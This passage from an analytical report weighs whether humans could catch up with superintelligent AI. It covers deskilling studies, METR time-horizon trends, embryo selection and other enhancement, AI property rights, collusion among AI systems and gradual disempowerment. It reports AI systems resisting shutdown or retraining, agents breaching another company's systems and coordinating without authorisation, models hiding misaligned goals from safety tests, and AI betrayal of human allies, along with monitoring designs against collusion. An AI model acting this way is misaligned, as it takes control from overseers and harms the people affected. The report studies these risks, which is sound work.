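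Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, but in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, so they seem to have lost some of a skill they already had. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups or the doctors' workloads may have differed.

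*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers worked on tasks with a software library they did not know, and half could use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, although keener learners may have been more likely to ask.

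AI can also teach well. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students alternately with a purpose-built AI tutor and in an ordinary active-learning class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

The design of the tool seems to matter a great deal. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a chatbot with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with the plain version did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students with no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse in an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

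All of these students and programmers were learning things that people already knew. A good AI tutor could bring many more people up to the level of today's experts, but only the Go and chess studies are evidence that AI can teach experts something new.

Japan had a strong reason to replace its foreign experts because they were so expensive. People who use AI may have less reason to learn to do without it. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff.

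### Other machines copy faster

AI systems learn from each other much more easily than people learn from them. Before teaching the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues taught the same kind of concepts to a weaker version of AlphaZero. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it did as well on the puzzles as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training against itself.

The same seems to be true of commercial models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, a follower four months behind stays at half the leader's level, without catching up or falling further behind proportionally.

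An AI lead can therefore be easy for another company to copy but very hard for a human mind to copy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use its abilities without acquiring them. Similarly, Ethiopia's imported rifles were enough to win at Adwa but left it dependent on foreign makers. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of an open-weight model can copy and modify it without asking anyone, but they still have to rely on its judgement wherever it is better than their own.

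### How fast the lead is growing

The most widely used measure of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

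*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly horizons have grown. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, but METR had so few long tasks that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

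ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more useful than the horizons for judging whether a follower could catch up. It could also be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

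*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looks at 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that longer tasks are not always harder. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

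Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks, but they remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In work like this, AI may not yet be far enough ahead of people for them to learn much from it.

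OpenAI's figures for its own research are also much lower than METR's. In October 2026, its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

He is probably right about the level, but it is less clear that he is right about the pace. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete at least 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth using an 80 per cent success rate. Both findings can be true if the length of task agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. Naam's figure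 matters more to anyone who has to depend on the result.

AI progress may be speeding up. METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's rough estimate that 80 per cent of the speed-up came from using AI to develop AI.

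Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Cotra said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wanted far more and better evidence. If METR is even roughly right, though, *a* has increased at Anthropic for a reason that could increase it again. Britain's growth did not speed up this way while Japan was learning from it.

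### Whether the lead has a ceiling

The first condition is that the leader slows down enough for others to improve faster. Physical limits guarantee that AI will slow down eventually, but the brain has tighter limits, so AI could stop improving at a level that no unaided brain could reach. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second at most, while electronic signals can travel more than a million times faster.

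Diminishing returns could slow AI much sooner, if each further gain needs far more computing power, data or research than the last. When METR visited Anthropic, it saw no sign of a major obstacle like this in the next twelve months. But its researchers changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the visit and had no confidence in this conclusion. A slowdown would give people time, but they would benefit only if they kept learning.

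In some tasks, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But people make mistakes at draughts that good programs can exploit. A limit on useful skill therefore protects the weaker player only if that player can get close to the limit.

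Superintelligent AI would probably have a smaller advantage in some work outside games than in chess. Even a clever forecaster can't predict the weather months ahead, because small measurement errors grow too quickly, and even a clever doctor has to wait five years to see whether patients in a drug trial survive that long. AI might find ways around such delays, such as a better early sign of whether a drug works.

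Japan needed to match Russia only in the waters and on the ground where they fought, and geography largely determined where that was. Similarly, humans could be much worse than AI at chess without losing out if the tasks that decided their terms with AI were like noughts and crosses, where skill beyond the human level brings no advantage. But persuasion, weapons design and AI research itself are more likely to be decisive, and nobody has shown that greater skill in any of them stops helping near the human level.

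## Proposals to raise human intelligence

Human enhancement means raising mental ability by changing the brain itself, through any genetic, medical or electronic means, rather than by study, which is how Go professionals improved with AI. Parents can already pay for one form of it, choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ. Other proposals are to edit genes, connect brains to computers or run a copy of a brain as software.

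### Choosing among embryos

A couple having IVF usually gets about five viable embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate its polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants that large studies have linked to IQ. The parents then have the highest-scoring embryo implanted.

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. What a couple can expect to gain depends on the number of embryos, n, and on the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, r². Among unrelated people, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15r. Siblings differ less because they get their genes from the same two parents, so only half the variance remains among them, and their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15r/√2. If m is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, the expected gain over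 an average embryo is

gain = m × 15r/√2

With ten embryos, m is about 1.54. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variation, r is 0.316 and the standard deviation among siblings is 3.35 points. The expected gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 IQ points.

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Going from five embryos to ten raises m from 1.16 to 1.54, but going from ten to a hundred raises it only to 2.51. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the gain from 1,000 embryos is only 1.7 times the gain from ten. That estimate uses an approximation, and the exact value of m gives 2.1 times, but no clinic can get 1,000 embryos from one couple. A better score helps more, though it has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

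The 5-point estimate also assumes that the score works as well among siblings as among strangers, though it usually works less well. Some variants predict IQ only because they mark a person's ancestry or the kind of home their parents provide, and siblings share both. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine, says the latest score for schooling explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but about 5 per cent among siblings. A drop that large would cut the gain by 42 per cent. Schooling probably depends on the family more than IQ does, so scores for IQ should lose less of their predictive power.

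Published estimates differ mostly because they assume scores that explain different shares of the variation in IQ. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) set the standard deviation among siblings at 7.5 points, which implies a score that explains half of the variation. No score has yet explained that much. Karavani and colleagues used an existing score that explained 4.3 per cent. Herasight, a company profiled in Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), has since published a score that explains 16 per cent, according to Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic account. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reported that a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, claimed 19 per cent in September 2026. The table applies the formula to each score and gives the expected gain in IQ points,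 before any losses within families.

| Score | Variation explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Worked example | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Herasight's claim | 16% | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Nucleus advertised a gain of 14 points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. But parents who skip the screening get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the expected gain from screening is 7 points, as the company acknowledges in its whitepaper. The 19 per cent figure also includes an upward adjustment for the unreliability of the test Nucleus used, which covers only verbal and numerical reasoning.

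The companies and their critics disagree less about the average gain than their language suggests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a hostile essay, reports a simulation in which selecting among ten embryos adds at most about 6 IQ points. Herasight's score gives almost the same figure if, as the company claims, it keeps 90 per cent of its effect within families. An earlier essay on the same site, *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, calls such predictions inaccurate and confounded.

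The critics have a stronger case about predictions for individual embryos. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus's evidence "failed to establish the accuracy of identifying the highest-IQ embryo". Nucleus said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). The watchdog could be right even if the average gain is 7 points. Karavani and colleagues tested a height score on 28 large families whose children had grown up. The score explained about 24 per cent of the variation in height, more than Nucleus claims for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families, and was shorter than the family average in 5.

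They also worked out what a couple of average intelligence could expect from ten embryos if the score explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child's predicted IQ would be 106, but the actual IQ would have a 95 per cent chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below 100. No one can yet check such predictions against adults. The oldest children born after this kind of screening were a little over five in 2025, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*.

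The gain from better scores is limited. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 per cent of what common variants contribute to IQ. If so, a perfect score based on common variants would explain about 31 per cent of the variation in IQ, and choosing among ten embryos would add about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis, reached the same limit using data available in 2016 and 2017. Including rare variants could raise the limit, but finding them would take far larger studies.

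A child conceived at the end of 2026 would finish a first degree in about 2048. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They thought much larger changes might come from making eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could take stem cells from the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from them, make more embryos and choose again. Repeating this would allow several generations of selection without waiting for children to grow up.

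If each round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add nearly 58. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the genetic differences it works on, and because a score based on ordinary people may fail for combinations of genes that no one has ever had. Lab-grown human eggs are still at the research stage. Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to make them from blood cells. Even if it succeeds, the children from the last round will need about twenty years to grow up.

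### Editing genes

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce, while gene editing could in principle change any variant. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, in whom he had tried to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Raising IQ would require many more edits. In a 2022 study of about three million people, Okbay and colleagues found 3,952 separate variants linked to years of education, nearly all with tiny effects. If a typical variant added 0.2 IQ points, an invented figure, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. But a variant can predict IQ just because people tend to inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that affects IQ. Such a variant is still useful for choosing an embryo, but editing it would not raise IQ. If only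 one in three of the chosen variants affected IQ, the same 10 points would take 150 edits, each with some risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere.

Editing could raise intelligence much more than selection because it isn't limited by the number of embryos, but no one has measured such a gain. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher and colleagues (2025) expect that editing many variants in an embryo will become feasible within three decades, though they modelled its effects on diseases, not IQ. If they are right about the timing, the first people to benefit might not start work until the 2070s.

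Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for edited children to grow up. In 2023 two pseudonymous writers, GeneSmith and kman, argued on the forum LessWrong that this might raise adult intelligence significantly. The main practical problem is getting the gene-editing molecules into brain cells. Blood and liver cells are easier to reach, because doctors can remove blood cells, edit them and put them back, and the liver readily takes up particles from the bloodstream. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia used such particles to treat a baby with a rare liver disease, correcting a single letter of his DNA. A treatment for intelligence would have to make dozens of changes in a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons without killing many of them.

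Even if delivery were perfect, many of the edits might do nothing in an adult, because the variants they change probably affect how the brain grows before birth and in childhood. Researchers could test adult editing in animals to learn how much it can do, long before anyone tried it on a healthy person.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software turns it into text or movement. So far these devices mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. Their software decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and got about one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with a man who also had ALS, but at only about 32 words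 a minute.

Something other than the electrodes may keep such devices slow. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people do very different tasks at a similar rate of about 10 bits per second. The rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. In typing, it depends on which keys a person presses, not how hard, because only the choice of key changes the text. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so this comes to 10 bits per second. By the same measure, the woman's implant reached about 5 bits per second, before allowing for its errors.

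If the limit of about 10 bits per second lies in the brain itself, extra electrodes will not raise it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that an advanced implant might eventually let people communicate as fast as they do over the phone. Someone with a phone can already question an AI system at close to that speed, so an implant would save them some typing but would not help them understand the answer.

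A device could still improve thinking without sending anything out of the brain. Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, which helps form memories, in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by roughly a third. An adult could have this gain within weeks of surgery instead of waiting decades. But the patients had a disease that often harms memory, and memory is only part of intelligence. No implant has yet made a healthy person more capable.

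### Running a copy of a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would have to map the neurons and their connections, measure how they behave, and build a simulation that behaves the same way. They have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to emulate it. Scientists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The total is probably no more than 5,000 even when related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. More money and staff could therefore speed the field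 up a great deal, but no one can confidently say when it might succeed with a human brain.

If brain emulation did succeed, the gains could be far larger than from any other method. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a living brain could do twenty years of study in about a week. Its operator could also train one researcher and run a thousand copies of her. But a faster mind would still have to wait for slow experiments. AI could use the same computers, so faster hardware would also help the AI that humans were trying to catch up with.

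A sped-up copy that is conscious and keeps the original's memories and values has a good claim to be a human who has caught up. Otherwise, it is closer to an unusual AI system. Zanichelli and colleagues cover only the engineering and deliberately leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, so their report does not settle which description would fit.

For everyone else, the copies' loyalties may matter more than their nature. Siam's foreign advisers helped it recover its courts because they were loyal to it, and loyal copies could help ordinary people in the same way. But whoever owned the computers could edit a copy or switch it off, which no employer could do to an adviser. After a thousand years of experience, a copy might also have little in common with the people it came from. Ordinary humans would then have to bargain with fast copies as well as with AI.

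### Sixty doublings in one childhood

Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 60 times in the twenty years a selected embryo takes to become an adult, increasing by a factor of about a billion billion. Starting from 16 hours, the task length would grow to far more than the age of the universe, so this can't be a forecast, but it shows how slow embryo selection is compared with AI progress.

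The mismatch would remain even if AI progress slowed dramatically. If task length doubled every two years, it would still grow about a thousandfold before the child turned twenty. For task length to double only once in that time, progress would have to be sixty times slower than it is now, and even then the child would have gained perhaps 7 IQ points.

IQ and task length are different measures, so we can't put both into the catch-up formula. Embryo selection raises intelligence once per generation rather than steadily, and the first improvement arrives after two decades. Brain implants could arrive sooner, but nothing yet suggests they would raise it much.

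### Stopping the leader to give humans time

The case for enhancement is strongest if AI development is halted, because humans then wouldn't have to outpace it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments should agree to halt its development. They see making humans smarter as one way to use the time a halt would provide. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed ways to greatly raise human intelligence, also wants AI development stopped.

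A halt would bring the leader's growth close to zero, so even slow improvement by the follower would narrow the gap. If it came before anyone built superintelligent AI, it would also lower the target for enhanced humans. They would need to be good enough at AI research to work out how to build such a system safely, or to show convincingly that nobody should, but they would not need to match it.

A few exceptional researchers might be enough for that, which makes a small average gain look more useful. On a bell curve, about 13 children in 10,000 have an IQ above 145. If selection added 7 points, about 45 would. But if the same curve held for the whole world, about 11 million people would already be above 145, and very few of them work on AI safety. Hiring more of them would be much quicker than waiting for the extra children to grow up. Enhancement adds something new only if it produces people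 well beyond today's range. That would probably take repeated selection or extensive editing, the methods furthest from use.

The halt would therefore have to last for decades, and all the leading countries and companies would have to keep to it. Research on algorithms and chips might continue during the halt, so AI could advance very quickly once it ended. None of the treaty powers halted its own development so that Japan or Siam could catch up.

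The calls for restraint in 2026 were much more modest. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported that month.

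After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. These were one company's responses to its own failures, and a twenty-year halt would last more than 500 times as long as the August pause.

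Governments did less. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks, but did not limit what either could build. There is little sign that any of this slowed the leader, and METR's November report on Anthropic found that progress was speeding up.

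### Safety, cost and consent

Even if a halt lasted long enough, there would still be strong objections to enhancement. One is that selecting for IQ also selects for other traits. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Selecting on several traits at once would avoid some of the added risk, but would reduce the gain in IQ. Mistakes made in editing an embryo could also pass to later generations.

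In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, but that scientists are divided. Karavani and colleagues reported that in 2019 American law did not restrict embryo screening for traits such as IQ, while China and Israel did not permit it. A programme that needed many countries to take part would have to overcome such differences.

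Cost is another problem. Nucleus has sold embryo scoring for $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and parents also have to pay for IVF. City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, so even free treatment would not benefit everyone equally.

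Merchant worries less about a genetic divide between users and everyone else than about how screening might reshape social institutions. That seems reasonable while the gain is a few uncertain points. It would be much less reassuring if enhancement became powerful enough to matter against AI, because a small group would then also have a large advantage over other humans. The companies have some reason to overstate the gain, but unequal access matters more the larger the gain is.

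Public support for screening embryos for intelligence is low. Surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were similarly negative before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and became much more favourable afterwards. Attitudes to embryo screening could change in the same way if screened children do well.

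Unlike an adult offered a brain implant, an embryo can't consent. One reply is that no child consents to the genes it gets by chance either. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns that parents may develop false expectations and treat the child as an object, and suggests that policymakers consider prohibition. Karavani and colleagues mention an ethicist who thinks parents have a duty to choose the child with the best prospects.

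That argument works best if parents choose an embryo for the child's own sake. Choosing one so that someone can deal with superintelligent AI in 2050 is harder to defend. The children might prefer to do something else, and the people relying on them would have to let them.

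## Whether humans could use rivalry among AI systems or prove their own strength

Siam regained jurisdiction over foreigners without matching Britain or France in wealth, industry or arms. Humans who could not match superintelligent AI might also get acceptable terms from it. They could benefit from rivalry between AI systems, use some systems as allies, or ensure that any system that mistreated them would be worse off for it. They would also need governments that could enforce whatever terms they got. Several writers have considered these options for AI, but the comparisons with the treaty powers are this report's own.

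### What rival AI systems might want from humans

Rivalry among strong states helped a weaker one only when a strong state cared more about getting something from it than about keeping its privileges there. France, for example, wanted warship orders from Japan. AI systems might similarly want human labour, electricity, chips, or recognition by human courts.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could encourage this kind of trade. At present, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly match the company's, so a capable system with different goals has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

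They think a promise not to switch AI systems off would achieve little, because humans could break it later. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. They propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might, for example, trade computing time to a system for a cancer cure. Each deal would be small, but a system that killed the humans it traded with would lose all future trade with them. Peace would then be the best choice for each side, as long as it expected the other to keep the peace too.

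Salib and Goldstein argue that a superintelligent system could gain by hiring people even if it were better than them at everything. They give the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot can't be used to look for primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so paying them to look after the machines would free chips for the search.

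This argument fails if the AI is short of something that humans also need. A person eats about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, and growing the food takes much more. If an AI is short of energy and can do that person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, hiring the person wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Even when trade benefits both sides, the human share may not be enough to live on.

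In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that humans could be safe even if their work were worthless. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other state would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. If many AI systems owned property under the same laws as humans, he argues, each would have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

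### Why they might leave humans out

In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AI will keep improving, so every system can expect to become obsolete and will want a rule that protects the obsolete. Filan thought AI systems might avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan expected this to be harder, and the slow progress of human enhancement supports his view.

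History also makes Assadi's argument look too optimistic. The treaty powers respected one another's property for decades while denying equal treatment to China and Siam. In the United States, slavery lasted for generations alongside secure property rights for white people. A group can protect its members' rights and deny the same rights to outsiders if everyone knows who is a member, and humans and AIs would be easy to tell apart.

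Assadi points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. In a story he tells in the interview, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. But these conquerors spared people who were useful as taxpayers or local rulers. The cases therefore support Salib and Goldstein, who expect humans to have something to sell, more than they support Assadi.

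He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. British settlers there destroyed a society that had far simpler technology and no central authority to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined the human economy.

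AI systems would first have to reach a deal among themselves. They could face the obstacles Fearon described, private information and the difficulty of making binding promises. They might show each other their internal workings, but Assadi notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at coordinating, though not perfect. Imperfect coordination could still be enough to leave humans without a say. Britain and France were far from perfect at it, yet in 1896 they settled the status of central Siam without consulting the Siamese.

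Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is more hopeful because he thinks designers can make collusion difficult. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from that report, he writes that collusion is easy when a few similar systems communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can instead use many different systems with opposing tasks and few channels between them, so that a single defector can expose a plot.

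Suppose ten AI systems each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a plot to deceive humans. If they decide independently, the plot has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of staying hidden. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 80 per cent, however many copies there are. The leading AI systems learn from much of the same internet text, so even systems from different companies may not decide fully independently. AI agents coordinated without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about how rival developers' systems would behave.

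Drexler's method also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's. He wants systems that have limited contact and treat each problem as a one-off, while they want systems that trade freely and repeatedly, so that each has a reputation to lose. Repeated trade and reputations would also help AI systems make deals with each other. Humans could use Drexler's method for systems they control and Salib and Goldstein's for systems they don't, but in a world full of independent AI traders they would lose much of the protection Drexler describes.

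None of this helps if a single system dominates. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build superintelligent AI might get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. Assadi agrees that such a system would have no reason to respect anyone's property, but he puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent.

Whether the runaway happens depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that do the research improve faster than the research gets harder, and progress accelerates. Assadi thinks r has recently been about equally likely to be above or below 1. He expects it to be lower in a runaway, because a runaway would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's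 research is a reason to think the risk is higher, but it doesn't test his point about chips, because AI companies have kept buying more of them.

### Allies whose loyalty is uncertain

Japan fought Russia with battleships built abroad because it could not yet build its own. Humans could similarly use trusted AI systems to design defences, monitor other AI systems and advise human negotiators. Because developers copy one another quickly, these trusted systems might stay close to the best available.

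But an AI ally, unlike a battleship, might change sides. The *Fuji* could not have decided at Tsushima to fight for Russia. Siam took a similar risk with its foreign advisers, but it could ask people who knew them, and an adviser who betrayed it could not have taken over the country. A capable AI system could behave well until betraying us served its goals. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments suggesting that AI models can hide misaligned goals during safety tests.

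Whether humans should rely on such an ally depends on how badly off they already are. Suppose a loyal system would raise their chance of getting acceptable terms to 50 per cent, and a disloyal one would cut it to zero. If their chance without the system is 10 per cent, they should use it as long as it is more than 20 per cent likely to be loyal, but if their chance is 40 per cent, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. People who have fallen far behind can therefore have good reason to accept an ally they should have refused earlier.

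Assadi thinks property rights would make loyal systems more common. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its costs only from systems that wanted to pay it back, so it would try to build those. But a system that is loyal to the company may not be loyal to humans in general. It could also repay the company for years and then turn against everyone.

Drexler proposes using AI without having to trust any one system. AI systems would compete to propose and criticise plans, and humans would choose between the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised AI would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported back. Large organisations already manage employees they can't fully trust in a similar way. This approach is probably the best way to use AI of doubtful loyalty, but humans still have to choose between plans they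 may not understand, and a rival who lets AI choose can act faster.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system ever plotted against them, and competition of this kind is central to its argument. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens.

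The Meiji government had its own reasons to teach children to read, since it needed literate soldiers, engineers and officials. A state that got its revenue and its soldiers from machines would have fewer such reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. Human learning would then slow down, although people would need to learn faster to close the gap with AI.

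Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose, again using invented growth rates, that humans start with 90 per cent of all income and their income grows by 3 per cent a year, while the income that AI systems control grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years the two incomes are about equal. After 40, humans are more than three times as rich as they were but have only about a tenth of the total. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

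A government might still be able to collect taxes, since a few large AI companies could be easier to tax than millions of workers, and data centres are hard to hide. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and is still a democracy, so governments that don't need to tax wages can still listen to voters. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and oil can't do the work of civil servants, as AI might.

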